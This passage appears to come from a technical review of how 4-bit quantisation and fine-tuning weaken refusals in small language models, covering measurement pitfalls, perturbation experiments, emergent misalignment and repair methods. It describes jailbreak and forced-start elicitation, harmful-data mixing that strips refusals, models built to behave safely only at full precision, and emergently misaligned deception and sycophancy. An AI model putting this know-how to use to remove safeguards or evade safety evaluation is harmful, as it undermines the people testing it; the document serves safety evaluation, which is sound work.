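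The first phrase search found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified in a sample. One model family wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the phrase list didn't match, and some refusals began after the first 200 characters, where the search stopped. The sample deliberately included extra cases of both kinds, but even without those extra cases, the search found only 60% of refusals.

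A corrected search caught 80% and showed that the refusal rate fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibration against the human labels, harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points, so treating every lost refusal as a harmful answer would have overstated the increase by about 80%. The calibration is rough because it uses only 100 replies and the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final label.

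The scoring rule can reverse the measured effect of quantisation. Abbas and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to measure whether SmolLM2-1.7B picks correct answers over made-up ones. Quantising the model to 4 bits raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the text of each answer and lowered it by 13.6 points when they scored the answer letters. Both changes were statistically significant.

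LLM.int8() rounds the model's intermediate calculations to 8 bits as well as its weights, which makes an answer depend on the other prompts in its batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantisation did. Two evaluators using identical 8-bit weights can therefore get different labels if they batch the prompts differently. NF4 did not have this problem.

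### Kaya's two shifts

Kaya kept the judge, prompts and runtime constant and asked whether 4-bit rounding affects refusal differently from other changes of the same size. If any change of that size makes a particular model refuse less, the direction of the shift depends on the model. If the direction depends on the exact pattern of rounding, builds of the same model can shift in different directions, and two careful studies of that model can reach opposite conclusions.

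The experiment covered Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the main tests used greedy decoding. Each model also had an 8-bit control. Its rates did not shift significantly, although only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word. The 8-bit controls changed 3% to 10% of labels, and the 4-bit builds changed about twice as many. Sampling alone causes as much change. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same original model disagreed on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B.

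There were two main tests. In the forced start, the evaluator supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. In the free start, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts in its own words. The table gives the change in harmful or fulfilled replies at 4 bits, in percentage points:

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
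|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B with the forced start and the −10.3 for Llama with the free start were significant after correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who ran only the forced start would conclude that quantisation had weakened Qwen2.5-3B and left Llama unchanged, while one who ran only the free start would infer that Qwen2.5-3B was unchanged and Llama had become more cautious.

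The 4-bit build of Llama fulfilled 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with the original's 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, so the fall does not mean that it was better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plain safe prompts hardly changed. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style requests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

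The free-start test also shows how small studies come to disagree. On a first set of 200 prompts, compliance fell by 14.5 points in Llama and rose by 10.0 in Qwen3-4B. Kaya then tested 400 new prompts, and the shifts shrank to 10.3 points in Llama and a non-significant 3.8 in Qwen3-4B. A study that stopped after the first set would have reported a rise in Qwen3-4B that did not hold up on the new prompts.

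For Qwen2.5-3B under a forced start, harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% by the judge's labels, an increase of 6.2 points. By human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because a few labels carry a lot of weight. The annotator labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's labels differed, but these contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from 50 randomly chosen pairs, 25 of which represented 393 prompts. One of those 25 pairs alone could change the estimate by 2.8 points. An increase is therefore well supported, but its size is very uncertain.

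### The matched-perturbation test

Kaya tested whether these shifts depended on the pattern of rounding by building models with altered rounding errors. If *W* is a model's original weights and *E* is the error that 4-bit rounding adds, the quantised model is *W* + *E*. Kaya reversed the sign of every error in one model, giving *W* − *E*. In three others, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and in another three, replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Two more models used half or double the real error.

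A small calculation shows why the pattern of errors might matter. Suppose six weights have errors of 0, +0.02, −0.02, +0.02, −0.01 and 0, and the model multiplies the second weight by 3, the fourth by 1 and the others by 0. The total error is 3 × 0.02 + 0.02 = +0.08. Reversing the sign of each error makes the total −0.08. Shuffling the original errors so that the second weight gets −0.02 and the fourth gets −0.01 makes it −0.07, and neither change alters the sizes of the six errors.

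The shifts, in percentage points, were:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

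The average shift was close to zero in the shuffled and random builds, and reversing the error gave a shift in the opposite direction in both models. Neither reversed build differed significantly from its original, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. The shift also grew almost in proportion to the error. These results are good evidence that the direction of the shift depends on the specific pattern of rounding.

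These results are weaker evidence that rounding affects refusal more than random noise does. Llama's six shuffled and random builds had a standard deviation of about 5 points, partly because the number of prompts was limited. Six builds are too few to define the normal range well, so another random build could plausibly reach −10.3. Any disturbance may also shift Llama slightly towards refusal, since its three shuffled builds averaged −4.8.

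That spread may matter more than the average when comparing studies. If two builds of one model have unrelated errors, and each error shifts the rate by an amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between the builds has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Two sound studies could therefore report changes in opposite directions. This variation is too small to explain the fall of more than 20 points that Kadadekar reports, and nobody has yet tested those builds with Kaya's prompts and judge.

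Changes in text quality can be a poor guide to changes in measured harmfulness. The half-size error raised Llama's perplexity by about 0.5%, which an ordinary quality check would probably miss, but compliance fell by 5.8 points. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged Qwen2.5-3B's text predictions more than any other working 4-bit build did, yet the forced-start rate fell by only 0.7 points.

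The study has several limitations. It covers three small models from two developers, and only two combinations of model and test went through the matched perturbations. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only forced-start replies. The main judge was itself a 4-bit Qwen model. Most results rest on one greedy reply per prompt, cut off at 128 tokens, so the shifts might differ with sampling, which most users have switched on. Kaya registered the tests in advance, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

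### Refusals with a thin margin

The margin of a refusal is the gap between the model's score for an opening that refuses and its score for an opening that complies. Quantisation changes both scores slightly. If the change in the gap is random, with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that a refusal with margin *m* flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−*m* / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refusal with a margin of half σ flips 31% of the time, one with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time, and one with a margin of 4σ almost never flips.

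The evidence supports the general idea better than the exact formula. According to Kaya's summary, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding and found that the refusals with the thinnest margins broke, but that the noise model predicted too few flips. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which score replies during training. At least 88.9% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. But when a quantised Qwen2.5-3B compared replies as a judge, 37.6% of its decisions flipped, against a predicted 23.6%.

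The same pattern appears in tests of social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen studied 50 quantised models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of answers flipped while the overall bias score stayed the same.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different mechanism. According to Kaya, they found that quantisation shrank margins in sixteen models rather than simply adding random noise, and that it affected some kinds of decision more than others. Shrinking alone can't flip a greedy choice, since half of a positive margin is still positive, but it makes the choice easier for any other error to flip.

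Neither random noise nor shrinkage explains why reversing the error reversed Kaya's shifts. Each build may also move many margins in the same direction. With noise alone, a refusal whose margin equals the noise's standard deviation, σ, flips 16% of the time. If the build also moves the margin half σ towards compliance, the chance rises to 31%, and if it moves the margin half σ the other way, the chance falls to 7%. On this account, the noise causes the churn and the shared movement changes the rate. No one has tested this directly on refusals.

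If margins matter this much, the choice of prompts matters too. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues that refusals of overtly harmful requests have wide margins and survive quantisation because safety training reinforces them directly. Kaya's results fit this argument, since the default 4-bit builds changed the harmful-output rate on plain requests, with no supplied opening, by less than 3 points in all three models. Abbas and colleagues' result for SmolLM2-1.7B is harder to reconcile with it, because the model's non-refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests rose by 18.5 points at 4 bits. Its refusals may have had thin margins before quantisation.

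### Internal measures of refusal

Evaluators would save a lot of work if they could detect a weakened build from its internal calculations, without generating and judging replies. One common measure uses activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones and call the difference the refusal direction. The model should be more likely to refuse a prompt whose activations lie further along this direction.

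In Kadadekar's study, the refusal direction barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ build, even those that lost the most refusals. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after quantisation stayed above 0.97, where 1 means identical. A build can keep the same direction and still refuse less, because a prompt's activations can move a long way along that direction without changing the cosine.

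Kaya measured that movement and found that it didn't predict behaviour either. In Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, 4-bit rounding moved the activations 0.80 units away from refusal, as expected. A random-noise build moved them 0.66 units and the MXFP4 build 0.61, but neither significantly increased harmful output. With a free start, the 4-bit rounding build moved them further, by 1.42 units, but its behaviour did not shift. Across 14 Llama builds, movement and behaviour were weakly correlated, but the build with double the error refused the most even though its activations moved away from refusal.

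Other measures are no better at identifying the dangerous builds. *Technical Report 146*, from the same project as report 142, reports that AWQ raised uncertainty about the first token and GPTQ lowered it, but builds of both kinds lost refusals. Kadadekar also identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantisation error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in others, but the ratio was no higher in the dangerous builds than in the rest.

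A model may recognise a harmful request and still comply. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures recognition separately from the reply, by checking which danger-related words are most available in the model's activations just before it answers. This distinguishes a model that no longer recognises danger from one that recognises it but no longer refuses, which an evaluator can't do from the replies alone.

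*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes the refusals lost when caches are quantised to an overlap between the channels that carry refusal and those with unusually large activations. It offers a 20-prompt diagnostic that may be a useful internal test for quantised caches. This explanation is consistent with the outlier explanation Xu and colleagues gave for their cache results, but it doesn't necessarily apply to quantised weights.

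### Why small, heavily trained models lose more

Small models usually lose more quality than large ones when quantised to 4 bits. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* compares more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints and reports greater losses in smaller models and in models trained on more text. A likely reason is that long training makes a small model use fine differences between its weights, which rounding erases. If a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model both train on 10 trillion tokens, the small one gets 10,000 tokens per parameter and the large one about 143.

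This pattern concerns general quality, and refusal follows it only loosely. Kaya cites work by Park and colleagues (2026) in which safety failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. At 4 bits, the link with model size is much less clear. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models and found that non-refusals rose by 4.0 points in the smallest, SmolLM2-135M, and by 18.5 points in one of the largest, SmolLM2-1.7B. Non-refusals barely changed in Llama-3.2-1B.

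An evaluator who compares model sizes only at 4 bits can mistake an interaction between size and quantisation for an effect of size alone. Suppose quantising from 16 to 4 bits raises harmful output from 20% to 32% in a 1B model, and from 12% to 14% in an 8B model. The gap between the two models is 8 points at 16 bits and 18 points at 4 bits. The additional 10 points are the interaction, and measuring it requires testing both models at both precisions.

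### Similar damage, different refusals

Different quantisation methods tend to make large errors on the same text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On ordinary web text, the correlation between the errors of the two methods in a pair averaged 0.82.

The weight errors behind this damage can still point in different directions. Kaya measured the cosine between the errors of three methods and those of plain rounding, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine was 0.32 for GPTQ, 0.13 for AWQ and 0.07 for MXFP4. Two builds can therefore change the model's response to a prompt by the same amount, with one moving it towards refusal and the other towards compliance. A high correlation on web text is no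 reason to expect the same shift in refusal.

### Testing a particular build

Evaluators need to test the exact file that people will run, because no known feature of a build reliably predicts its refusals. Someone can also design a model to behave well only at full precision, so a clean result for the original does not show that the quantised version is safe.

The evaluator runs three files in the same runtime with the same template: the original, the build being tested and an 8-bit control that rounds only the weights. LLM.int8() is a poor control because its output for a given prompt depends on the rest of the batch.

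The prompts should include plain harmful requests, harder ones such as jailbreaks, where the model is closer to switching between refusing and complying, and harmless requests in the same style. Without the harmless set, the evaluator would have mistaken Llama's extra caution for better judgement. A forced start can reveal a weakness that ordinary prompts miss, so evaluators can add it as a stress test and report its result separately.

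Evaluators need enough prompts of each type. When Llama was quantised to 4 bits, the labels on its replies changed for 17% of the jailbreak prompts. If labels change that often but the true rate of harmful replies stays the same, an evaluator needs about 570 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the quantised model's rate is within 5 percentage points of the original's. People should then label a sample of the replies to separate harmful answers from broken ones.

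If the build fails, Kaya's results suggest trying 8 bits where memory allows. Q4_K_M is another candidate because it shifted neither of the two models Kaya tested it on. Either replacement is a new build, so it needs the same test.

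## What fine-tuning does to refusal and harmful output

Fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even when the training data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends it. How much it weakens refusal depends on the examples, the training settings and partly on chance, so two people who follow the same procedure can produce noticeably different models.

### Variants and their fair comparisons

The training data give a first idea of what to expect from a variant:

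| Training data | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| General instructions: everyday questions with answers | Fewer refusals, because almost every example shows the model answering |
| A narrow task, such as writing database queries | A small loss if the task is harmless; possibly broad misbehaviour if it is harmful |
| A professional domain, such as medicine or law | Fewer refusals within the field; unclear outside it |
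| Reasoning distillation: a larger model's written-out reasoning | Fewer refusals, and sometimes harmful content in the reasoning before a safe answer |
| Safety data: harmful requests paired with refusals | More refusals, probably including some of harmless requests |

Some uploaders also remove refusals deliberately, so their copies should decline almost nothing.

The evidence for these expectations is weaker for professional domains than for reasoning, partly because many of the published comparisons use the wrong baseline. On reasoning, Fraser and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who concluded that training on written-out reasoning can increase safety and privacy risks more than other fine-tuning on harmless data does.

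The fair comparison for a variant is with the model its maker started from, usually an instruction-tuned release. A base model, which has had only pretraining, is a poor substitute. For example, a base model might refuse 10% of harmful requests, answer 40% and produce unrelated text for the rest. After training on everyday questions, it might still refuse 10% but answer 80% and produce unrelated text for only 10%. Its harmful-output rate would have doubled with no change in its refusal rate, because it had learned to answer questions.

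With any measure of safety, comparing a quantised instruction-tuned model with its base model can also hide a loss caused by quantisation. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports SafetyBench scores of 50.3 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, 62.6 for the instruction-tuned model and 57.5 for a 4-bit build of the instruction-tuned model. An evaluator who compared the 4-bit build with the base model would call it 7.2 points safer, even though quantisation had lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by 5.1 points.

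Some variants, such as the medical model Meditron and most of DeepSeek's distilled models, start from a model without refusal training, so their low refusal rates don't show that medical or reasoning data removed refusal behaviour. To isolate the effect of the specialised data, an evaluator would need to compare each variant with a second model fine-tuned from the same starting model on ordinary instruction data.

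### Harmless data can weaken refusal

The finding dates to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on three public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. They used the officially recommended training settings, and GPT-4 judged the model's replies to harmful requests.

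| Training data | Harmful output before | Harmful output after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also rose, from 5.5% to 31.8%, after training on Alpaca. The damage varied by topic, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. An average over all topics therefore understates the loss in some of them.

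Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca but measured a much lower rate of harmful output, 3.1% averaged over three runs. They trained LoRA adapters and tested on a subset of AdvBench, whereas Qi and colleagues used their own test set, based on usage policies. AdvBench's blunt requests are probably easier to refuse. Because the setups differ, neither figure measures the effect of Alpaca in general.

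A small amount of harmful data increased harmfulness far more than the harmless data had. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the rate in Tan and colleagues' test rose from 3.1% to 40.4%. Someone who collects training data from the web may not notice that 5% of it is harmful.

### Which examples do the damage

Researchers have since tried to identify the harmless examples that weaken refusal most. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues that points to examples formatted as lists, bullet points or mathematics. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts a model's activations towards compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples generally weakened safety more than training on examples picked by other methods, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left models safer than the original instruction-tuned versions.

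Tan and colleagues mixed 10% harmful examples into three datasets and got harmful-output rates of 57% with SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 44% with Alpaca and only 22% with the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The low GSM8K rate need not contradict the finding about mathematics, because these mixtures measure how well the other 90% of the data offsets the harmful part, which may differ from the effect of that data alone. Lyu and colleagues found in 2024 that training on GSM8K weakened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

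### Why refusals give way

One possible explanation is that refusal depends largely on the first words of a reply, so training that changes how replies begin can undo it without affecting much else. Nearly every reply in an instruction dataset opens with the answer itself, and training on thousands of them makes that kind of opening more probable for all requests, including harmful ones. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If fine-tuning cuts those odds by a factor of 20, the probability of a refusal drops to 49%.

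Tan and colleagues also found changes deeper in the network. They converted the activations at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat directly into text. In the original model, activations from about layer 20 onwards produced refusals for nearly all harmful requests. In a model fine-tuned on a larger share of harmful examples, even activations from layer 30 produced refusals for fewer than 20%. These percentages are rough because refusals were identified by a phrase search. Fine-tuning also moved the activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together, which would not be expected if it had changed only the opening words of responses.

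A third account follows the weights during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The difference between each copy's weights and the original weights gives a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights along each:

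movement at step *t* = (weights at step *t* − original weights) · *V* / |*V*|

where *V* is the direction and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A safety score from a reward model fell from about 5 to below 1.

Early in fine-tuning, the weights moved quickly, by about 6 units, but the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly while the score collapsed. At least in this run, a checkpoint that passes a safety test may therefore have weights close to those of one that fails. Wang and colleagues also pushed the weights directly along the two directions, and safety fell or rose as expected. This is good evidence that the directions affect safety, though other changes during fine-tuning may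 also contribute to the loss of safety.

The same method gives each training example a risk score. The score is how far training on the example would move the model's weights along the danger direction, minus how far it would move them along the safety direction. The weight update has to be scaled to a standard length first, because otherwise examples with short answers score high even when they do little damage.

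These accounts are compatible, since a drift in the weights could both blur the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests and make compliant openings more likely. But they suggest different remedies, because a method that protects only the first few words of a response would leave the deeper changes in place.

### Training settings

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same examples generally led to more harmful output when the learning rate was larger or the batches were smaller. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 0.00002 to 0.00005, and reduced the batch size, the number of examples per update, from 128 to as few as 16. Smaller batches mean more updates, so with 14,624 examples, one epoch takes about 114 updates at a batch size of 128 and 914 at a batch size of 16.

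The effect of longer training is less clear. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful output generally increased with more epochs. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it was slightly lower after five epochs than after one, and they suspect that overfitting had made the model's answers worse, including those to harmful requests. If harmful output falls after long training, the model may therefore have become less capable rather than more cautious.

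### One recipe, five seeds

Many of these results come from a single training run per condition. Fraser and colleagues studied how much such a result depends on chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on a random subset of Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They loaded the models at 4 bits and trained LoRA adapters for five epochs, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002. They saved the model after every epoch and repeated each run with five random seeds.

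Fine-tuning two models on two datasets, with five seeds and one checkpoint for each of five epochs, produced 100 checkpoints. A control experiment on Llama produced another 50. The checkpoints generated replies to the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The labels for these replies came from a Mistral model that SORRY-Bench's developers had trained for the task, which also ran at 4 bits.

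Harmful output rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, and it either rose again or stayed at the higher level with further epochs. The size of the rise varied with the seed, even when the data and settings were the same. It varied most for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 40 replies.

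Some of the gap comes from sampling the replies at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts and a rate near 78%, sampling alone would typically produce a range of less than 5 percentage points across five runs. The rest is probably due to the training seed, although the widest gap in a study always includes some chance variation. Scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0, where replies are not randomly sampled.

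A spread of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Two equally safe recipes, run once each, could therefore differ by as much as 11 points by chance. With five runs each, that falls to about 6 points. These numbers come from the worst case, so most comparisons should vary less, but a claim that one recipe is 5 points safer than another still needs several seeds.

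Fraser and colleagues also tested the same checkpoint repeatedly and found that results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Llama's average harmful output was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral's showed no clear difference. Toxicity scores did not always rise when a model fulfilled more requests.

The control experiment tested whether the damage came from the content of the data or from the training process itself. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers, using the same quantised loading, LoRA adapter and number of updates. The model ended up producing far less harmful output than after training on the datasets' answers. With the Dolly questions, it became safer after one epoch but ended slightly less safe than it began. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new content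 or a new style of answer.

These conclusions are weaker because the paper leaves unclear which versions of the two models were tested. The text describes both as instruction-tuned, but the links lead to the base versions, which developers publish separately. If the experiments used the instruction-tuned versions, the rise in harmful output reflects lost refusals. If they used the base versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and much of the rise could come from their learning to answer questions, as in the invented example above.

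The control has the same problem. A base model's own answers are often poor, so training on them would not teach it to answer well, and its harmful output would stay low for that reason. The finding about seeds holds either way because it compares runs that share a starting point. Confirming the size of the safety loss and the explanation for it would require repeating the experiment with starting models identified by their file hashes.

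### Emergent misalignment in small models

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that refusal tests would not detect. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave violent and hostile replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment". An emergently misaligned model can produce harmful content in reply to an innocent question, whereas a model that has only stopped refusing produces it on request.

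The largest test that includes small models mostly did not find the effect in them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 code examples. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from the general effects of fine-tuning. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions.

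Only two models were significantly more misaligned with both training seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others, the smallest with 30 billion, showed the effect with only one seed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not show it.

This result is reassuring about insecure code but is weaker evidence about other data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with medical data was between 0% and 9%. Kaplan's Qwen3.5-9B also shifted after training on harmful medical advice, but only with reasoning switched off.

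The format of the data may explain part of the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. They tested only models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, but if the same holds for smaller ones, insecure code is a weak test of whether a small model is vulnerable.

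It is unclear how model size affects emergent misalignment below 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect, but the largest models strongly influence that figure. They also cite a study by Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which found the opposite tendency, but it was not statistically significant. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's small size to rule out emergent misalignment in a variant.

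The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original headline result used eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards, which gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Li and colleagues found that misbehaviour was most common on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. The correlation between misbehaviour and this distance averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A test should therefore include prompts both near and far from the training topic.

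*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful design. Its EMERGE benchmark has 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. Twelve of the 13 training datasets have a control with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment.

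EMERGE also separates refusals from other failures. It counts a refusal as a safe reply to a dangerous request, but excludes refusals to factual questions because they contain no answer to check. It excludes incoherent replies in both cases. Models with the same overall rate could have very different profiles, so a single misalignment score may hide the behaviour that matters for a particular use. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, which is risky because three models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study changed with one seed but not the other.

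### Fine-tuning and quantisation together

People who run small models often use a copy that someone has both fine-tuned and quantised. To find out whether the two effects add up, an evaluator needs four builds from one original:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned | 20% | 30% |

If the effects in this invented example were additive, the build with both changes would give harmful output on 22% of requests (5 + 2 + 15). It does so on 30%, so the interaction is +8 points.

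An older study, *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), tested fine-tuning and quantisation separately but not together. The attack used automatically rewritten versions of 50 AdvBench prompts. It succeeded on 64% of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on 100% with two fine-tuned variants. With the 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit quantised builds of the original model, it succeeded on 38%, 42% and 86%.

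Their fine-tuning results are also hard to interpret. A database-coding variant of Llama-3-8B scored 68%, compared with 62% for its original, a difference of three prompts. Qwen2-7B already scored 100% before fine-tuning, so its score could not rise. CodeLlama appears beside the chat version of Llama-2, although Kumar and colleagues list it as a descendant of plain Llama-2, so its higher score may not reflect anything that training on code removed.

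Fine-tuning could either increase or decrease the effect of quantisation on refusals. If fine-tuning narrows a refusal's margin without reversing the refusal, quantisation can then reverse it. Under the simple noise model of thin-margin refusals, rounding reverses a refusal with a margin of three standard deviations about 0.1% of the time. If fine-tuning first cuts the margin to one standard deviation, that rises to 16%. But fine-tuning may already have reversed every fragile refusal, leaving few for quantisation to reverse.

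Rounding also erases some of the small weight changes from fine-tuning and enlarges others. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a change from 0.08 to 0.09 disappears because both values round to 0.10. A change from 0.02 to 0.03 becomes five times as large because the rounded weight moves from 0.00 to 0.05. The quantised variant therefore contains a distorted version of what the model learned, which could make it refuse more or less often.

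A LoRA adapter can also produce different builds depending on when the model is quantised. Someone can merge the adapter into the 16-bit weights and quantise the result, or keep it separate and attach it to a model that is already at 4 bits. Fraser and colleagues trained their adapters on 4-bit weights, so a user who merged one into the 16-bit model would be applying it to weights it was not trained on. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) addresses training on quantised weights and proposes restoring safety by projecting the adapter's changes back towards directions that preserve refusal.

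### Repairs during and after training

The simplest repair is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Harmful output fell from 31.8% without refusal examples to 21.8% with 250 and 19.7% with 500. Using 1,000 brought no further gain (22.1%), and all three rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Another option is to stop fine-tuning earlier. For the models that became emergently misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code version was not significantly worse than the secure-code one. By that checkpoint, the insecure-code version had learned 93% of the task on average. This result applies only to models with at least 30 billion parameters, because the smaller ones did not become emergently misaligned. The late collapse in Qwen3-8B's safety score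 suggests that early stopping might also protect refusals in a small model, but that evidence comes from only one run.

Repairs can also take place during quantisation. Tan and colleagues' method, Q-realign, chooses the settings of an 8-bit quantiser to keep the activations for harmless requests close to their previous values and push those for harmful requests away from the harmless ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with 5% harmful data, harmful output fell from 40.4% to 7.9%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. With 10% harmful data, the rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

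The damaged models ran in floating point and the repaired ones at 8 bits. Without an ordinary 8-bit build of the same damaged models, the comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the repair. Plain 8-bit rounding changes most models very little, so it is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 30 points, but it could explain a few of them. The knowledge test also can't show whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is the most likely side effect of pushing the two groups apart.

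Wee and colleagues developed a 4-bit quantisation method that keeps the quantised model close to the instruction-tuned model and pushes it away from the base model on the tokens where those two models differ most. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the SafetyBench score from 57.5 to 60.1, recovering about half of the loss from quantisation. Since SafetyBench is a poor guide to refusal, the method still needs to be tested with harmful requests.

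### Testing a fine-tuned variant

A test of one fine-tuned model supports a claim about that model, even if other seeds would have given different results. A claim about the training procedure, such as "training on our customer-service data does not weaken refusal", needs several complete training runs with different seeds, and five is a reasonable minimum. The analysis should treat each run as one observation, because putting 400 prompts to one model does not measure how much results vary between runs.

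For every seed, the evaluator tests each checkpoint that someone might release, including the final one. Picking the checkpoint that scores safest biases its measured rate of harmful output downward. If 25 checkpoints are equally safe and random variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest measured rate will on average be about 3 points below the true rate. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

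The comparison should include these models, all in the same runtime and with the same chat template:

| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The exact model that training started from | Shows the refusal rate before fine-tuning |
| The fine-tuned variant, with several seeds | Shows the average shift and how much it varies |
| A copy trained on the starting model's own answers | Shows how much the training procedure changes without new content |
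| The starting model, quantised | Shows the effect of quantisation alone |
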